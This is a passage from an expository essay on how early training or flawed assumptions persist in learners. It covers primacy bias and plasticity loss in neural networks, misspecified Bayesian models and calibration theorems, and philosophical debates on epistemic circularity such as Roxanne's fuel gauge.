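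Kleinman and colleagues found this pattern in larger networks, and it was stronger in deeper ones. The network gave the same answers whichever path had done the learning, so nobody could have identified that path by testing the network's answers.

In another experiment, early training did make the answers worse. Kleinman and colleagues gave a network 2,000 of the 10,000 entries in a table, and it had to fill in the rest. This is possible when the table has a simple structure, as film ratings would if they depended on only five tastes. The network trained first on a table with ten underlying patterns and then on one with five. If it spent too long on the more complex table, it filled in the simpler one badly. Starting with a table of two or five patterns did no harm.

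The harm also disappeared when the network was given 3,000 or 4,000 entries of each table. Many different tables fit 2,000 entries, and early training affects which one the network learns. With more entries, fewer tables fit. Early training here works much like a prior, which matters most when evidence is scarce. Its effect is also hard for the network itself to detect, because the network can match every entry it was given and still be wrong about the others.

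### An agent that could not use its own evidence

Like the people who avoided two-legged bees, a reinforcement learner makes choices that determine what it sees next. If a badly trained machine fails to improve, it may have gathered poor evidence, or it may be unable to learn from good evidence.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated these explanations using agents that store their experiences in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. They define "primacy bias" as a tendency to overfit early experiences, learning their peculiarities so closely that later learning suffers.

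In one experiment, an agent had to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After it had collected 100 experiences, the researchers updated its weights 100,000 times on those alone, then let it train normally. It still had not recovered after almost a million new experiences.

Nobody would train an agent like that in practice, so their other experiment used a milder version. They updated an agent nine times for every step it took, and it performed badly. They then gave all the data it had collected to a fresh agent with random weights and the same settings, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected good enough data but had become unable to use it. The fresh agent did have an advantage, because it started with a large and varied store of experience and never had to train on only a handful of examples.

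### Why resets help

To reduce the influence of early training, Nikishin and colleagues periodically replaced the weights in an agent's last few layers with random ones, or all its weights if the network was small. They kept the replay buffer, which stores the agent's past experiences, and the agent relearned from it. The earliest experiences were often still in the buffer, but they were now a small share of it.

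On a set of simulated control tasks, resets raised one type of agent's typical score from 501 to 656. With 32 updates per step, where early overfitting should be worst, resets more than doubled the score. Performance collapsed after each reset but often recovered within a few thousand steps. Resets discard learned weights but keep the past experience stored in the buffer, whereas Jarvie's imaginary scientist kept her verdicts and threw away the evidence. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful.

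A reset can correct a flaw without detecting it. Engineers set a schedule, and the program resets the weights whether or not anything is wrong. On one task, making a simulated cheetah run, the agent already did well without resets, and adding them only caused brief drops in its score. By contrast, Anderson and Perlis's metacognitive loop, though crude, responded only to signs of trouble.

Some later methods do check for problems first. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), describes one that sets the strength of each reset by the share of units that are barely active. Another, which can serve as a test, freezes the agent's old final layers and adds new ones without changing the output at first. If the agent then improves a lot, the old layers had been limiting its progress.

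Loss of plasticity is the general name for this decline. The survey defines it as the network's final error on its latest task minus the error of a fresh network trained on that task alone. The first network's own error isn't enough to calculate this difference, since an error of 10 percent may be the best that any network could do.

Starting again also has a drawback when the learner no longer has its old data. *FIRE* (2026) tested full resets in continual pretraining, where engineers continue training a language model on new text. The reset models did poorly because losing what they had learned outweighed any gain in their ability to learn.

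### Rival explanations

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the heavy early training on a simpler task. The agent's estimates of future reward became enormous and badly wrong, even for situations in its own buffer. The overfitting that Nikishin and colleagues blamed doesn't account for this error, because an agent that had overfitted its first experiences should be right about them.

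They think the trouble starts with actions the agent has never tried. The agent overestimates the value of these actions and uses those estimates as targets for further learning, which pushes its other estimates up too. In their experiments, each reward was at most 1 and counted 1 percent less for each further step into the future, so the total value could never exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99), or 100. A person who knew this could recognise an estimate above 100 as false, but the agent had no way to check its estimates against that limit.

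Most of these agents eventually learned, but those with more early training took longer. When Hussing and colleagues rescaled the signals entering the last layer to a fixed length, the estimates stopped diverging and the agent began to learn at once, without a reset. They also saw estimates diverge at arbitrary times in ordinary training, so "primacy" is a misleading name for at least part of the problem.

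Dead units, which output zero for every input, may be another cause. They get no gradient through which they could recover. Klein and colleagues report that reviving them helps agents in some video games but helps less in simulated control tasks. Dead units can't be the only cause, because linear networks have critical periods without them.

A third explanation is that weights grow too large during training. Large weights can make the gradients unstable and push units into states where they hardly respond to their inputs. Klein and colleagues find that general methods for keeping weights and signals in a normal range often work better than methods designed to preserve plasticity. They also say that researchers have shifted their focus from early overfitting to possible causes they can measure, such as dead units and growing weights, but often can't tell whether these are causes or symptoms.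 Several faults probably produce the same decline. Whichever fault affected Nikishin and colleagues' failing agent, a fresh agent could still learn from its data.

### Whether larger networks escape

A network with more weights than it needs might avoid the problem by using spare ones for new material. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, tested this by training pairs of networks of the same size. One member of each pair trained first on the target data, the material the researchers cared about, and the other trained first on something else. Both then went through the same second phase, three-quarters of it on the target data. Harwani and Zheng define primacy sensitivity as the gap in loss, or error, that remains however long the second phase lasts:

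Δ(N) = lim t→∞ [ loss(other data first, t) − loss(target first, t) ]

N is the number of weights and t is the number of training steps. A positive Δ means starting with the other data left the network permanently worse at the target. In practice, training continued until performance on the target stopped improving.

The first experiments used small networks that classify images of digits, clothes or Japanese characters. The "other data" were real images with random labels, which a network can only memorise. The first phase lasted 30,000 updates. The second lasted 120,000, and every fourth update used new random labels. Narrow networks that had started with random labels were clearly less accurate at the end than their partners, but this gap almost disappeared in wide networks.

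By the end, the narrow networks had mostly forgotten the random labels from the first phase, but the harm remained. An early error can therefore disappear from a network's answers and still affect how well it learns later material.

Harwani and Zheng also compared the units that were most active after each phase. Narrow networks reused more of the same units, which suggests they had to repurpose units already used for the random labels, while wide networks could use others. The pattern was less clear for the most active of these units, and it doesn't explain why repurposing a unit should be hard.

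Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with about 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. Each model spent the first half of its training on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish. The second half was three-quarters English for all of them. At every size, the models that had not started with English were worse at predicting it at the end. The larger models also got more data, which Harwani and Zheng argue kept those models short of capacity.

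Their remedy, Exposure Therapy, mixes some of the later material into training from the start. At each step, the program has a 30 percent chance of replacing the scheduled batch with English text from a fixed sample containing a tenth of the English data. This reduced the English loss at all three sizes and also improved the average over English and the other material. In separate tests on small text classifiers, smaller models needed more exposure, up to 20 or 30 percent of updates, to reach 90 percent of their partners' accuracy.

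These results are harder to interpret than those from the image networks, because the models also differed in how much English they were trained on. The schedule for the largest model is as follows.

| Training of the 1-billion-weight model | Steps on English | Steps on other material |
|---|---|---|
| English first | 75,250 | 10,750 |
| Other material first | 32,250 | 53,750 |
| Other material first, with Exposure Therapy | about 48,400 | about 37,600 |

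The model that started with English trained on more than twice as much English as the other. This wouldn't matter if both models had learned all they could, and Harwani and Zheng judge that each half was long enough for that. But the largest model trained on only about 1.4 bytes of text per weight in the whole run, which is very little for a language model, so more English might still have helped. A model trained on the second half alone would show whether the early code or German did harm, merely took the place of English, or even helped.

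Exposure Therapy likewise gave the model 50% more English and a more even mix of the two materials, which could account for part of its benefit. It also ran throughout training, so the experiment can't show that the benefit came from early exposure. It helped in several other arrangements, including the more usual order of English first and specialised material later. When the second phase contained none of the earlier material, it made little difference to how well the model learned code or mathematics but still helped with German and Finnish.

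There is other evidence that larger models lose plasticity later. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes repeated tests of how efficiently language models with 5 million to 314 million weights learned Vietnamese, which was not part of their main training. Models across this range lost plasticity, and the smaller ones lost it earlier. This happened even when the mixture of languages in the main training stayed the same, so plasticity loss doesn't require a change in the training data.

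### A weaker learner or a false belief

A reduced ability to learn is different from a persistent false belief. A person with poor eyesight may misread many signs without holding any false theory about signs. Similarly, the network was first trained on blurred pictures, but its later mistakes don't show that it still "believes" anything in particular from that training.

When researchers taught a network something false, later training usually removed it. Achille and colleagues' networks recovered from training on scrambled labels, and Zhang and colleagues' network stopped classifying threes as eights. The runaway reward estimates came closest to a persistent false belief in these experiments, but even they were usually corrected eventually. Labels and reward estimates are simple cases, though, because later training contradicts them directly. Later training might never contradict a false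 claim about history, and many other answers might depend on that claim.

To find out whether such a claim survives, researchers have to test for it specifically, as they do when they implant false facts in language models. A general measure of later learning isn't enough, because a network may learn new material easily and still keep an old falsehood that the new material doesn't contradict. A network that has lost plasticity would probably also be slower to give up a false belief when given good evidence against it, but these experiments didn't test that.

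## What a Bayesian learner can doubt about its own assumptions

Unlike a neural network, an ideal Bayesian reasoner cannot lose its ability to learn. If it keeps an early error despite plenty of relevant evidence, the cause must be in its initial assumptions about which hypotheses to consider and how probable each one was.

### Small probabilities and zero

Updating by Bayes's rule, which statisticians call conditioning, can overturn a false belief that a learner holds with high confidence. Suppose a learner gives a probability of 0.999 to the hypothesis that a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and 0.001 to the hypothesis that it is fair. It then sees ten heads in twenty tosses. That result is about 27,000 times as probable with a fair coin as with the biased one, so the learner's odds that the coin is fair become about 27 to 1.

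If the learner had given the fair coin a probability of zero, no number of tosses could have raised it, because Bayes's rule only multiplies the prior, and zero times anything is zero. Being certain of one hypothesis has the same effect, because it gives all the others a probability of zero. Nor can the learner update toward a possibility it has never thought of, because that possibility has no prior to multiply.

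Cromwell's rule is the advice never to give a possible event a probability of zero. It is named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Nobody can follow the rule exactly, because a dart has to land somewhere, but the probability that it lands on any one exact point is zero. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), therefore applies the rule only to events that one can't reasonably ignore.

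A learner can sometimes discover that it was wrong to give something a probability of zero. The statistician Joseph Kadane, commenting on Dawid's article, imagines a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. Her probabilities don't contradict one another, but on the first dry odd-numbered day she observes something she considered impossible. P(E) in Bayes's rule is then zero, so the rule gives no answer, but she does find out that something is wrong. A learner whose hypotheses give every possible observation some probability, however small, never gets such a clear warning.

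### Certainty about the least bad hypothesis

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens when all of a learner's hypotheses are false. As evidence accumulates, the learner's probability gathers on the hypotheses that fit the data least badly. The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which tells how much worse a hypothesis predicts each observation, on average, than the truth would. If a coin's true chance of heads is t and a hypothesis puts it at h, the divergence is

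d(h) = t × log(t / h) + (1 − t) × log((1 − t) / (1 − h))

This is zero when h equals t and positive otherwise. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give an approximate formula for the posterior after n observations:

posterior of h ≈ prior of h × e^(−n × (d(h) − d*))

Here d* is the smallest divergence among the learner's hypotheses. Because the formula subtracts d*, the learner's confidence in its best hypothesis depends on how much better that hypothesis fits than its rivals, not on how well it fits in absolute terms.

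*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) illustrates this with a fair coin and a learner that allows only four values for the chance of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The learner's belief settles on 0.6. If it starts with equal priors and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses, it gives 0.6 a probability of more than 99.8 percent. After 100 heads in 200 tosses, it considers 0.6 more than 600,000 times as probable as 0.3, the next most probable value. The additional tosses make it much more confident in 0.6 without moving its estimate closer to the true value of 0.5.

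A learner that allows only 0.25 and 0.75 as a coin's chance of heads never settles on either if the coin is fair, because both values fit equally badly. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.75 by three, and each tail divides them by three. Once heads are ten ahead, the learner gives odds of almost 60,000 to 1 for 0.75, and if tails later go ten ahead, it gives the same odds for 0.25. Someone who watched these reversals would suspect the learner's assumptions, but at most moments the learner assigns nearly all its probability to one value.

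Having many hypotheses doesn't remove the problem. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for hypothesis spaces whose members can't each be described by a finite list of numbers. If the space doesn't contain the truth, the posterior still gathers near the closest hypotheses.

Esponda and Pouzo point out that a misspecified learner can keep getting relevant evidence and still explain it best with a false theory. A customer who stops going to a good restaurant after one bad meal has a different problem, because she could correct her belief by eating there again.

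### A hundred alternating tosses

In the example with four values, anyone who looks at the list can see that 0.5 is missing. A flaw is harder to find in an assumption that all the hypotheses share.

Suppose a learner assumes that a coin's tosses are independent, meaning that one result does not affect the next. It knows nothing about the coin's bias, so it starts with a uniform prior, which treats every probability of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It then sees 100 tosses that alternate between heads and tails.

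The learner estimates the chance of heads at 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. It would have reached the same estimate from 50 heads and 50 tails in any other order, because order carries no information if the tosses are independent. In a blog post, *Analogy between (a) model checking in Bayesian statistics…* (2024), Gelman argues that it is good for Bayesian inference to give ridiculous answers when a model is faulty, because people then know to fix the model. Here the estimate looks sensible and the uncertainty has shrunk as it should, so the result gives no such warning.

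Counting how often the result switches from one toss to the next reveals the problem. Independent tosses of a fair coin should switch about 50 times in 99 chances, with a standard deviation of about 5. These tosses switched 99 times, about ten standard deviations more than expected.

A learner with a second hypothesis could have discovered this by ordinary updating. The rival hypothesis might be that the coin switches at a fixed but unknown rate, with a uniform prior on that rate. The probability of the whole sequence under each hypothesis is as follows.

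Independent tosses: 1 / (101 × 1.01 × 10²⁹) ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻³²

Unknown switching rate: 1/2 × 1/100 = 0.005

The large number in the first line is the number of ways to arrange 50 heads among 100 tosses. In the second line, 1/2 is the probability of the first result, and 1/100 is the probability of 99 switches in a row, averaged over all possible switching rates. The sequence is therefore about 5 × 10²⁸ times as probable under the rival hypothesis. A learner that gave that hypothesis a prior of one in a billion would favour it by the 34th toss and be practically certain of it by the hundredth. If the prior were zero, the learner's probability for the hypothesis would stay at zero regardless of the evidence.

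A learner can try to protect itself by reserving a little probability for "none of the above", but Gelman and Shalizi object that this isn't a small technical repair, because Bayes's rule requires the probability of the data if none of the listed hypotheses were true. Suppose the learner treats every possible sequence as equally likely in that case. The alternating tosses then favour "none of the above" by a factor of about 8, but so does any jumbled sequence with 50 heads. To make alternation count for more, somebody has to specify that the unknown alternatives include coins that tend to alternate, which is the idea the learner lacked.

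The damage depends on what the learner has to predict. If it predicts the number of heads in the next 100 tosses, it will expect 50, give or take 7, and if the pattern continues there will be exactly 50. If it bets on single tosses, it will accept even odds on bets that it is sure to lose. Gelman and Shalizi point out more generally that a false model's effect on the quantities people care about can range from nil to profound.

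### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

A learner can try to catch such errors by comparing its forecasts with what happened. The learner with the alternating coin would pass the usual test of calibration, since its forecasts soon stay close to 0.5 and half the tosses are heads. Dawid considered more demanding tests, which check calibration on a subset of occasions chosen by any rule that uses only information from the past. One such rule selects only tosses that follow a head. The learner gives heads an average probability of about 0.52 on those tosses, but they all land tails.

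Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must be certain of passing any such test in the long run. Take a weather forecaster who learns each day whether it rained before she forecasts the next. Let f be her average forecast of rain on the selected days so far, and r the proportion of those days on which it rained. She has to give a probability of 1 to the claim that, if the selected days never run out,

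r − f → 0

The proof treats her errors as winnings in a fair game. Her error on a given day is 1 minus her forecast if it rains, and 0 minus her forecast if it doesn't. By her own probabilities, the error she expects is always zero, whatever has happened before. Now add up her errors on the selected days, dividing the first by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on. Mathematicians call such a running total a martingale, because its expected next change is always zero. A single error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the total can never exceed

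1/4 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = π²/24 ≈ 0.41

A martingale with bounded variance converges to a finite value with probability 1. But if her errors kept averaging 0.1, the total would grow like 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which increases without limit. So her average error must shrink to zero.

All the probabilities in this proof are the forecaster's own, so the theorem describes what she has to believe, not what the weather will do. She will normally turn out to be right if her hypotheses include the truth, but she is just as certain when they don't.

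Dawid illustrates the problem with temperatures. Suppose that each evening a forecaster names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below. After 100 days, the maximum has been above the temperature she named 80 times. By her own probabilities, the chance of a count that high is less than one in a billion. But those probabilities also make the results independent, like tosses of a fair coin, so she still has to give a probability of one half to the next maximum being above the temperature she names. If she adjusts her forecasts to fit her track record, which seems sensible, she becomes incoherent.

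Dawid took this as a problem for the theory of coherence. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, so by Cromwell's rule they should not give miscalibration a probability of zero. He suggested that a person should treat her own probabilities like a computer program for medical diagnosis, using them while they seem to work and changing or replacing them when they don't. He admitted that nothing guarantees the replacement will do better.

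Kadane accepted the theorem but found its conclusion harmless. He took it to mean that a forecaster believes she will, in the infinitely distant future, have learned everything about the next day's rain except what is pure chance. No finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a claim about infinity, and a forecaster with a complete set of probabilities has already decided how she would respond to each possible history. He added that no human being could produce such a set, because that would require anticipating every future discovery in meteorology. His defence therefore applies to an ideal forecaster, whereas the person with 80 warm days out of 100 has probably failed to think of something.

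Dawid doubted that any prior could be calibrated whatever happened, but he did not rule it out. Oakes ruled it out in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985). For any prior, there is a possible world where the chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. When the forecast is 0.3, for example, it rains with probability 0.8. If the forecaster gives 0.3 on infinitely many days, it will rain on about 80 percent of them. A wider prior would produce different forecasts, but those would be miscalibrated in another world of the same kind.

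Real weather doesn't depend on forecasts, so Oakes's proof gives no reason to expect any particular forecaster to fail. But it does show that, whatever the forecaster's prior, there is some possible world in which its certainty is wrong.

### Whether this certainty is immodest

In 2013, the philosopher Gordon Belot made a similar complaint about Bayesian learners in general. Bayesians often cite theorems showing that a learner's beliefs converge to the truth with probability 1. Belot argued that these theorems are a liability, because the learner has to dismiss in advance the cases in which it would fail, "forbidding a reasonable epistemological modesty". The learner gives those cases a total probability of zero, even though they can be typical in another mathematical sense.

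The topological idea of "typical" can be explained with a game. Two players build an endless sequence of heads and tails by taking turns to add any finite number of tosses. A set of sequences is typical if the second player can always steer the result into it, whatever the first player does. For example, she can stop the proportion of heads from ever settling down by alternately adding enough heads to bring it above 99 percent and enough tails to bring it below 1 percent. The set of sequences in which the proportion never settles is therefore typical. A learner who assumes independent tosses gives this set probability zero, and no finite number of observed tosses can change that.

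Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues argue in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that the standard they find in Belot's argument defeats itself. Even someone who believes that a coin is fair violates it, because she is certain that the proportion of heads will approach one half, and the sequences in which it does are not typical. This has nothing to do with how she updates. To satisfy the stricter form of the standard, she must give every untypical set a probability of zero, which makes her certain that the proportion will swing between the extremes forever. That certainty is stranger than the first, and no evidence could change her mind about it either.

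In 2016, Adam Elga defended Bayesians in a different way, by dropping countable additivity, the usual assumption that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Without it, a learner can believe that a coin will land heads 10 percent of the time over any finite stretch but 90 percent of the time in the limit. Elga argued that such a learner can admit a real chance of converging to a falsehood. Cisewski and colleagues disagree. The learner in his example thinks that the coin will change its behaviour at some point, but after any number of tosses it is certain that the change is still to come, so it remains sure that it is on the way to the truth. In their own variant, the learner is modest enough to know that its beliefs won't converge, but only because it knows that no finite number of tosses will ever move it from 50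 percent, so it can't learn from them.

By their own standard, modesty depends on whether people with different opinions can settle their disagreements with shared evidence. They rely on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If two people agree about which events have probability zero, each is certain that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event will shrink to zero as they see more of the same evidence. Someone who thinks every morning that the world will probably end that afternoon is coherent, but only equally pessimistic people could reach agreement with her, so she counts as immodest.

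People who disagree about what is impossible can still use this standard if each replaces her opinion with a weighted average of everyone's. She can keep nearly all the weight on her own view, as long as the others get some. If the learner with the alternating coin gave even a billionth of the weight to someone who suspected a switching rate, the 100 tosses would persuade it to adopt that person's view.

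Cisewski and colleagues show convincingly that topology is a poor test of a learner's modesty. But agreement between learners isn't a reliable sign of truth when they all share the same flaw. Two learners might both assume that a coin's tosses are independent but start with different views about its bias. If the tosses alternate between heads and tails, both learners' estimates will approach 0.5, and neither learner will notice the pattern. Averaging opinions works only if someone in the group has already thought of the missing possibility.

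### Checking a model against data

Gelman and Shalizi think that statisticians escape this difficulty in practice by doing something other than updating. They distinguish the statistician from the Bayesian agent, an imaginary learner that can only apply Bayes's rule to a fixed set of hypotheses and is certain that one of them is exactly true. The statistician who uses this agent knows that in social science all of the hypotheses are false, and wants to find out whether they are false in a way that matters.

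They recommend posterior predictive checks for this. These checks compare the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. To check the learner with the alternating coin, a statistician would draw a chance of heads at random from the learner's posterior, simulate 100 independent tosses with that chance, and record some feature of them. She would repeat this thousands of times, then check whether the same feature of the real tosses is unusual among the simulated values.

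| Feature | Real tosses | Simulated tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 50 | about 50, give or take 7 |
| Heads in the first half minus heads in the second | 0 | about 0, give or take 5 |
| Number of switches | 99 | about 49, give or take 5 |
| Longest run of the same result | 1 | about 7 |

The simulations would almost never produce 99 switches, because the chance is about 1 in 10³⁰. She can therefore reject the assumption that the tosses are independent without having another hypothesis. Gelman and Shalizi compare this to physics around 1900, when anomalies such as Mercury's orbit showed that something was wrong with Newtonian physics before anyone had relativity to replace it.

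They also describe a study in which such a check changed the conclusion. Gelman and Gary King were studying how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias, the degree to which districts favour one party, in American state legislatures. They began with the usual model, which assumes that redrawing shifts the bias by the same amount everywhere. A graph of the data against the model showed that it didn't fit, since the bias before and after an election was much more closely related in states that had not redrawn their districts. When they allowed for this, they found that the main effect of redrawing was to reduce partisan bias, not to help either party. They discovered this from the graph, without calculating the probability that either model was true.

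Passing a check is weaker evidence for a model than failing one is against it. The alternating tosses pass the first two checks in the table perfectly, but those checks are easy to pass even when tosses aren't independent. Gelman and Shalizi use the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which a model would probably fail if it had the error being tested for. Counting switches is a severe test of independence, unlike counting heads.

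A journal published Gelman and Shalizi's paper in 2013 with several replies. In one of them, *The humble Bayesian* (2013), Morey, Romeijn and Rouder agree that Bayesians should check their models, but think Bayesian theory can accommodate this. A Bayesian can limit herself to stating the odds between her hypotheses, without claiming that their probabilities add up to 1. For example, she could consider a coin's bias hundreds of times more likely to be 0.6 than 0.3 without believing that it is either. They also complain that Gelman and Shalizi have no theory of when improbable data should count against a model, which they need because improbable data never strictly contradict a model.

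Using odds removes the false certainty but doesn't help find the missing hypothesis. The complaint about improbable data is fair, and Stephen Senn adds a practical version in the same issue. If a simple model passes its check, the statistician will probably use it as though she had always known it to be true, and so underestimate her uncertainty. He also asks whether she should check after each batch of data or only at the end, because the answer might affect which models survive. With the coin, someone who checks after every toss will eventually see a suspicious run even if the tosses are independent.

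### Choosing what to check

Many Bayesians would say that the statistician is still updating. They would argue that she notices the alternation because she already thought a coin might alternate. On this view, her full prior was always wider than the one she wrote down, and the check is a rough substitute for a calculation she can't carry out.

*Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian* (Kruschke, 2013) offers some support for this from psychology. People see a disc that shades from light at the top to dark at the bottom as a bump, and the same disc upside down as a hollow, apparently because they have learned that light usually comes from above. Some psychologists explain perception in general as Bayesian inference over a vast store of familiar patterns. If they are right, spotting a pattern on a graph is also Bayesian inference, though Kruschke claims only that it might be.

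He also shows how a badly chosen check can miss a real fault. He generated 50 data points from a curve, with a few outliers, and fitted a straight line, although the points visibly bent upwards. He measured the bend as the height of the two end points above the line minus the height of the two middle points above it. About 12 percent of simulated data sets bent at least as much, so the check gave no good reason to reject the line. He then fitted a model that allowed for curvature and outliers, and estimated the curvature at about 0.23, with a 95 percent interval from 0.20 to 0.26. He warns that an analyst can keep inventing measures until one rejects the model, or stop at the first one the model passes, depending on which result the analyst wants.

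Kruschke concludes that after noticing a misfit, people should skip the formal check and build a larger model. His example is weaker evidence against checks than it looks, because his measure of misfit used only four of the 50 points, and outliers had inflated the linear model's estimate of ordinary scatter. A better measure would probably have caught the curve. He also had to notice the curve himself to know which term to add, and only then could the larger model confirm it.

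Gelman and Shalizi reject the broader Bayesian advice to include in the prior every hypothesis one is willing to entertain. They argue that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might be true, and that a model containing them all would be too unwieldy to use or understand. Instead, they expand a model step by step as checks reveal particular faults. The two camps therefore analyse data in much the same way, and disagree mainly about whether noticing a fault is part of Bayesian inference.

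Under either account, somebody must still choose what to look for. Improbability alone can't guide the choice, because if the tosses are independent, the alternating sequence is exactly as probable as any jumbled sequence with 50 heads. Every data set also has some feature that would be astonishing if someone had specified it in advance, such as its exact list of results. Switches are worth counting because people know from experience that things sometimes alternate. Gelman and Shalizi advise statisticians to design each check around an error that would spoil the conclusions they care about, so they must imagine the error at least roughly. A Bayesian who prefers a wider prior must also imagine it, in enough detail to calculate with.

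The learner could run such checks on itself if an engineer programmed it to. But if the checks covered only the first two features in the table, the learner would keep passing them for as long as the tosses alternated.

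## Whether a source of belief can check itself

The learner with the alternating coin could at least check its model against the tosses. In a more extreme case, a person tests a source of belief using only that source, which may be an instrument, a witness, or a faculty such as eyesight or memory. Philosophers disagree about whether such a test is worth anything.

### The track-record argument

The obvious way to find out whether a source is reliable is to see how often it has been right. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked whether this works for sense perception. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, set out the argument in five steps, which go roughly like this for a woman who wonders whether to trust her senses:

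1. On many occasions, her senses indicated something, such as a goldfinch outside the kitchen window.
2. Those things were true.
3. So her senses indicated those things, and those things were true.
4. So her senses were accurate on those occasions.
5. So her senses are generally reliable.

She can accept step 1 because she remembers what she seemed to see. Steps 3 and 4 follow from the first two, and step 5 is an ordinary generalisation from a sample. Step 2 is the difficulty, because to know that there really was a goldfinch, she has to look, or ask someone who looked. A camera doesn't help, because somebody has to look at the photograph. Alston imagines a science of ecology so advanced that ecologists could work out where a goldfinch must have been, as astronomers worked out where Neptune was before they saw it. But people would have needed their senses to develop that science and collect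 its data.

Successful predictions can't independently show that the senses are reliable, because people have to use their senses to check whether a prediction came true.

The woman never uses "my senses are reliable" as a premise, but she takes it for granted in practice whenever she accepts that something she saw was really there. Alston called this epistemic circularity. He calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability must rely on that source. By definition, then, nobody can show that a basic source is reliable without relying on it. Alston's substantial claim is that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are basic, which he presented as plausible but did not claim to have proved.

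Alston nevertheless thought the argument could justify its conclusion. On his view, someone who seems to see a goldfinch is justified in believing there is one, as long as she has no reason to think otherwise. She doesn't first need to be justified in believing that her senses are reliable. If she did, she would presumably need a further justification for relying on that belief, and so on without end. If he is right, she can justifiably accept step 2 and reason from it to step 5.

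However, the argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts her senses, because that person won't accept step 2. Alston later stressed another weakness, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*: crystal-ball gazers can also say that if their method is reliable, its record shows that it is. The argument therefore doesn't separate good sources from bad ones, which is usually why people ask whether a source is reliable.

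### Roxanne's fuel gauge

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel illustrated the problem with an example. Roxanne's car has a working fuel gauge, but she has no idea whether it works and no other way to tell how much fuel she has. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, tells the story over ten days. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so Roxanne believes that the tank is full. She then notes that the gauge read "full" and the tank was full, so the gauge was right. She does the same on each of the next nine days. Having recorded no errors, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

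If the gauge had been broken, Roxanne would still have believed whatever it showed and recorded ten successes out of ten. Her record has a probability of 1 whether the gauge works or not, so by Bayes's rule it doesn't change the odds that the gauge works.

Now suppose she also measures the fuel with a dipstick every day and notes whether it agrees with the gauge. If the gauge works, they agree with a probability of 0.95, and if it doesn't, with a probability of 0.5. Ten agreements then multiply the odds that the gauge works by

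(0.95 / 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 613

If she started with even odds, she should now be 99.8 percent sure that the gauge works. A disagreement would have been evidence that it was broken, because disagreement is ten times as likely with a broken gauge as with a working one. Nine agreements and one disagreement would favour a working gauge by only about 32 to 1.

It is harder to say which of Roxanne's steps was wrong. According to many theories of knowledge, people can gain knowledge from a reliable source before they know that it is reliable. If so, Roxanne knows each day how full the tank is, and she also knows what the gauge reads, so she seems able to infer that the gauge was right each time and is therefore reliable. The philosopher Stewart Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge.

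One could require a learner to know that a source is reliable before she learns anything from it. But she would have to find that out from another source, which she would also first have to know was reliable. Since she has a limited number of sources, she would eventually come back to one she had already used. Ancient sceptics knew this difficulty as the problem of the criterion, and concluded that people should suspend judgement.

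Some philosophers try to stop the regress by exempting certain beliefs from the requirement. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared these beliefs to hinges, which must stay put for a door to turn. Crispin Wright argues that people are entitled to trust their basic sources without evidence, because otherwise they couldn't investigate anything. Critics reply that this shows only that trusting those sources is practical, so a sceptic can still ask whether they are reliable.

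### Where Roxanne goes wrong

Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, argues that arguments like Roxanne's are always illegitimate. Tea-leaf readers can also produce a flawless record if they check every reading with more tea leaves. Since so many bad sources can support themselves this way, Bondy thinks a source's support for itself gives no one a reason to trust it.

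Michael Bergmann thinks it matters whether the person already doubts the source. Someone who has reason to doubt her colour vision can't restore her trust in it by looking at more colours. This suggests circular reasoning might be harmless when nobody doubts the source. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Roxanne doesn't doubt her gauge. She just doesn't know whether it works, and after ten days she still seems to have learned nothing about it.

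Steup (2013), in *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, defends some circular reasoning for a different reason. He argues that nobody can defend the reliability of memory without using memory, and that if this were a fatal defect, nobody could make a good case that anything is reliable, even a car. He agrees that it is foolish to confirm a crystal ball's reliability by gazing into it, and dogmatic to trust a witness only because she says she is reliable. But he thinks a listener can critically examine a rich body of testimony from a witness to judge how far to trust her. He doesn't say this is safe whenever the witness is not in doubt. The method might work partly because long testimony gives an unreliable witness many chances to contradict herself.

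According to Barnett, Roxanne goes wrong on the first day, when she fully believes a gauge that she has no reason to trust, and the circularity adds no further mistake. Suppose the gauge shows only whether the tank is more or less than half full, and she thinks it equally likely that the gauge is perfect or that it is guessing. The probability that a given reading is correct is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

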